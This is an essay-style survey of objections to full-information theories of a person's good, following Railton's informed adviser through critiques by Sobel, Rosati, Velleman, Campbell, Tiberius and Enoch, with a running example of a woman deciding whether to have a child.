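Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two have different needs. Suppose Ines is wondering whether to check Saturday's forecast. A fully informed Ines already knows whether it will rain, so she has no wish to check. If Ines's good were whatever her informed self wanted for itself, checking would do her no good. But if the informed Ines were going to become her actual self again, she would want that self to check. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an adviser who has learned to appreciate fine wine. He may want an expensive bottle for himself but not want his actual self to want one, because his actual self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price.

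Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't explain how the adviser should adjust its own desires to suit the actual person. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this doesn't show that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. An adviser could likewise want Ines to work hard for reasons that have nothing to do with her good. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person is one who wants what is good for someone, and the theory was meant to define what is good for someone.

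Asking the adviser to imagine being in Ines's position helps, because it would then have to live with its own advice. But it might still judge her life by its own standards. The philosopher David Sobel worries that an adviser used to near-perfect knowledge would see an ordinary life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

### Knowing each life from within

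The best-known objections concern how the adviser could become fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He thinks a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, much as Paul says of transformative experiences. The adviser must therefore live each of Ines's possible lives, and there seem to be two ways to do this.

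The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would affect the later ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already lived through many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. If the adviser lived as a parent first, it might spend the childless life's quiet weekends missing the child or enjoying the break from parenting. If Ines never had a child, she would feel neither. Reversing the order would distort the adviser's experience of life as a parent instead.

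Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all its memories at the end. It would then experience each life as Ines would, but it couldn't compare them while living them. When its memories returned, it would have to judge every life from a new viewpoint, formed by suddenly remembering them all. Sobel doubts that remembering a life from such a viewpoint is enough like living it. He also suspects that the process would drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that it stays sane, but an adviser that could do so might be too unlike Ines to speak for her.

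In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that the difficulty goes beyond memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one has to be a certain sort of person. A sensitive person can't enjoy being free of other people's feelings, and an obtuse person doesn't notice what the sensitive one values. To appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change character so completely that it would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating one flavour doesn't change the eater's character.

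Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. That is fair, but anyone who defines a person's good by the adviser's preferences must assume that those preferences exist, and so should give some account of what they would be.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Similarly, an obtuse person may not care what a more sensitive version of herself would want for her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. This gives the adviser some authority over an obtuse person who wishes she were kinder, but not over one who is content as she is.

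### The same facts told differently

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raises a problem that would remain even if an adviser knew everything. The same facts can be presented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. Ines could learn how tiring a baby is from a table of the hours of sleep parents lose, or from a film of one long night. The film might put her off when the table didn't, even if she could work out everything in each from the other. Framing effects show that wording alone can have a similar effect.

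Brandt wanted people to represent the facts as vividly as possible, but there may be no single most vivid way to do so. We could show Ines both the table and the film, but what she then wanted might depend on the order or on how long she spent on each. To choose the presentation that leads to sensible desires, we would already need to know which desires are sensible.

Velleman also points out that no actual person could know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make this possible. We could do this in many ways, and the resulting advisers might want different things. Railton offers two reasons to expect a definite answer. We can usually say how a small correction would change someone's desires, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a long series of small corrections might lead to A+. People with similar beliefs also tend to have similar desires. But he admits that the first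 argument works only if the order of the corrections makes no difference in the end, which he calls a "big 'if'". Sobel's cases are a reason to think the order would often matter.

### When the advisers disagree

We could accept that there are many possible advisers and rely on them only where they agree. A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's survey of replies to Sobel, suggests that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other. Hansson treats an undecided agent's rankings similarly.

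Suppose all of Ines's advisers think that having a child with her parents living nearby would be better than having one without their help, but they disagree about whether she should have a child at all. The partial ranking then settles where she should live if she has a child, but not whether to have one. This may accurately describe her situation, but accepting it means giving up the hope that full information would decide between her viewpoints. The more ways of presenting the facts we allow, the less the advisers are likely to agree on.

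Another option is to let the advisers vote. crazy88 and a co-author considered this for an artificial intelligence that has to work out what a person values. The AI would simulate versions of her that had developed from different starting times along different paths, and some of these would form a parliament that votes and trades. No member would have to live every life or lose its memory. But members could misjudge lives they hadn't lived, and the result would depend on which versions were chosen. For instance, if most paths drove the person mad, choosing members at random could produce a parliament with a mad majority.

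The two writers accept that such faults might be fatal in a definition of a person's good, but think they may be tolerable in a method of estimating it. That is reasonable, but it means the parliament can't be what makes one life better for Ines than another, so we would still need an account of what it is estimating.

### Advisers who rely on testimony

The adviser may not need to live the lives. Gwern's survey describes a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that someone could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up its viewpoint. Dougherty and colleagues made a similar point with their Mystery Closet. The adviser could therefore ask many parents and childless people about their lives. It would not have to change character or worry about the order in which it lived the lives.

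The adviser would then lose its special position, since it would know each life only as well as its witnesses could describe it. Parents and childless people would also judge by different preferences, so the adviser would have to decide how much weight to give each group, just as Ines already had to do with her present and later selves.

### Comparing lives in pairs

Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, tries to defend the version with forgetting. Campbell's adviser relives a person's possible lives two at a time, as often as it likes, and says which felt more satisfying. A life scores two points for each win and one for each tie. A tie means the adviser can't tell which life was better. Ties needn't be transitive. If X ties with Y, and Y with Z, but X beats Z, then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.

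Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's pleasure and a philanthropist's at the same moment. But we can compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream even though nobody can taste them separately at the same moment. Rosati's reply about ice cream is weaker here, because the adviser only has to report how satisfying each life was, not decide which to want.

The scoring can make a ranking depend on which other lives are on the list, however. Suppose walking and parenthood tie, and we add a slightly worse version of one of them, which loses to the original but ties with the other life:

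| Life added to the list | Walking | Parenthood | Added life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with a bad back | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parenthood with less help | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Campbell holds that two lives tie only when they are almost equally satisfying, so it hardly matters which of the top two ranks first. This is less convincing if the adviser can't decide between two lives because they are so different.

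The larger problem is that the method replaces preference with satisfaction. Campbell allows that a person's most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, and that even a fully informed version of that person might not want him to live it. So Ines might learn from the method which life would feel better, but she would still have to decide how much that should count.

### Comparing standpoints in pairs

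We can compare standpoints in pairs, just as we can lives. Lonnie is in a better position to choose a drink if he knows he is dehydrated than if he doesn't, and we can see this without imagining a Lonnie who knows everything. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that appealed to what a person can know rather than to everything there is to know.

This approach works when moving from one standpoint to another corrects an error, but it does not guarantee that the improvements lead to one best standpoint. A parent may have learned what it is like to love a child, while a non-parent has learned what it is like to have thirty years of free weekends, and neither standpoint simply corrects an error in the other.

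In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) doubts that we should want a single standpoint anyway. One example is a politician in a novel who is held hostage in his own house and, when he finally gets outside, notices how beautiful his garden is. He had been too absorbed in his career to see this, but he wouldn't live well if he thought only about flowers from then on. Tiberius argues that we can learn some of what is valuable only by being absorbed in it, and that we can't be absorbed in everything at once. Living well therefore requires moving between perspectives and sometimes stepping back to reflect on them. This is good advice for someone who can move back and forth. Ines could spend one weekend in the hills and the next looking after a friend's baby, but she can't become a parent for a while and then go back.

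### Value that doesn't depend on preference

David Enoch argues that theories like Railton's can't explain why we should consult an informed self. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, Enoch thinks, improving someone's information before asking what she wants makes sense only if her good doesn't depend on her answer.

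Sobel replies that there is another reason to inform her. If she wants something because she has a false idea of it, then in a sense she doesn't want the thing as it really is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between flavours and vary their order, and we could do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. This answers Enoch only if we can give the person an accurate idea of her options. Sobel accepts that an idealisation that can't ensure this loses its justification, and he had argued in 1994 that we don't know how to give someone an accurate idea of whole lives. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

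Enoch's alternative can avoid most of these difficulties. If love, knowledge and achievement are good for Ines whatever she wants, an informed adviser is just a reliable source of evidence about what each life contains. The adviser can make mistakes, and it doesn't matter whether a perfect adviser is possible.

But this gives up the link between a person's good and what she could come to care about. Railton wanted to preserve that link because he thought an account of someone's good shouldn't be "intolerably alienating" to her. Shemmer adds that philosophers turned to desires because they had lost hope of finding an independent account of what is good. Even if we had a list of such goods, we would have to decide how much a parent's love for a child counts against a walker's freedom. The parent and the walker might agree on the list but weigh the goods on it differently.
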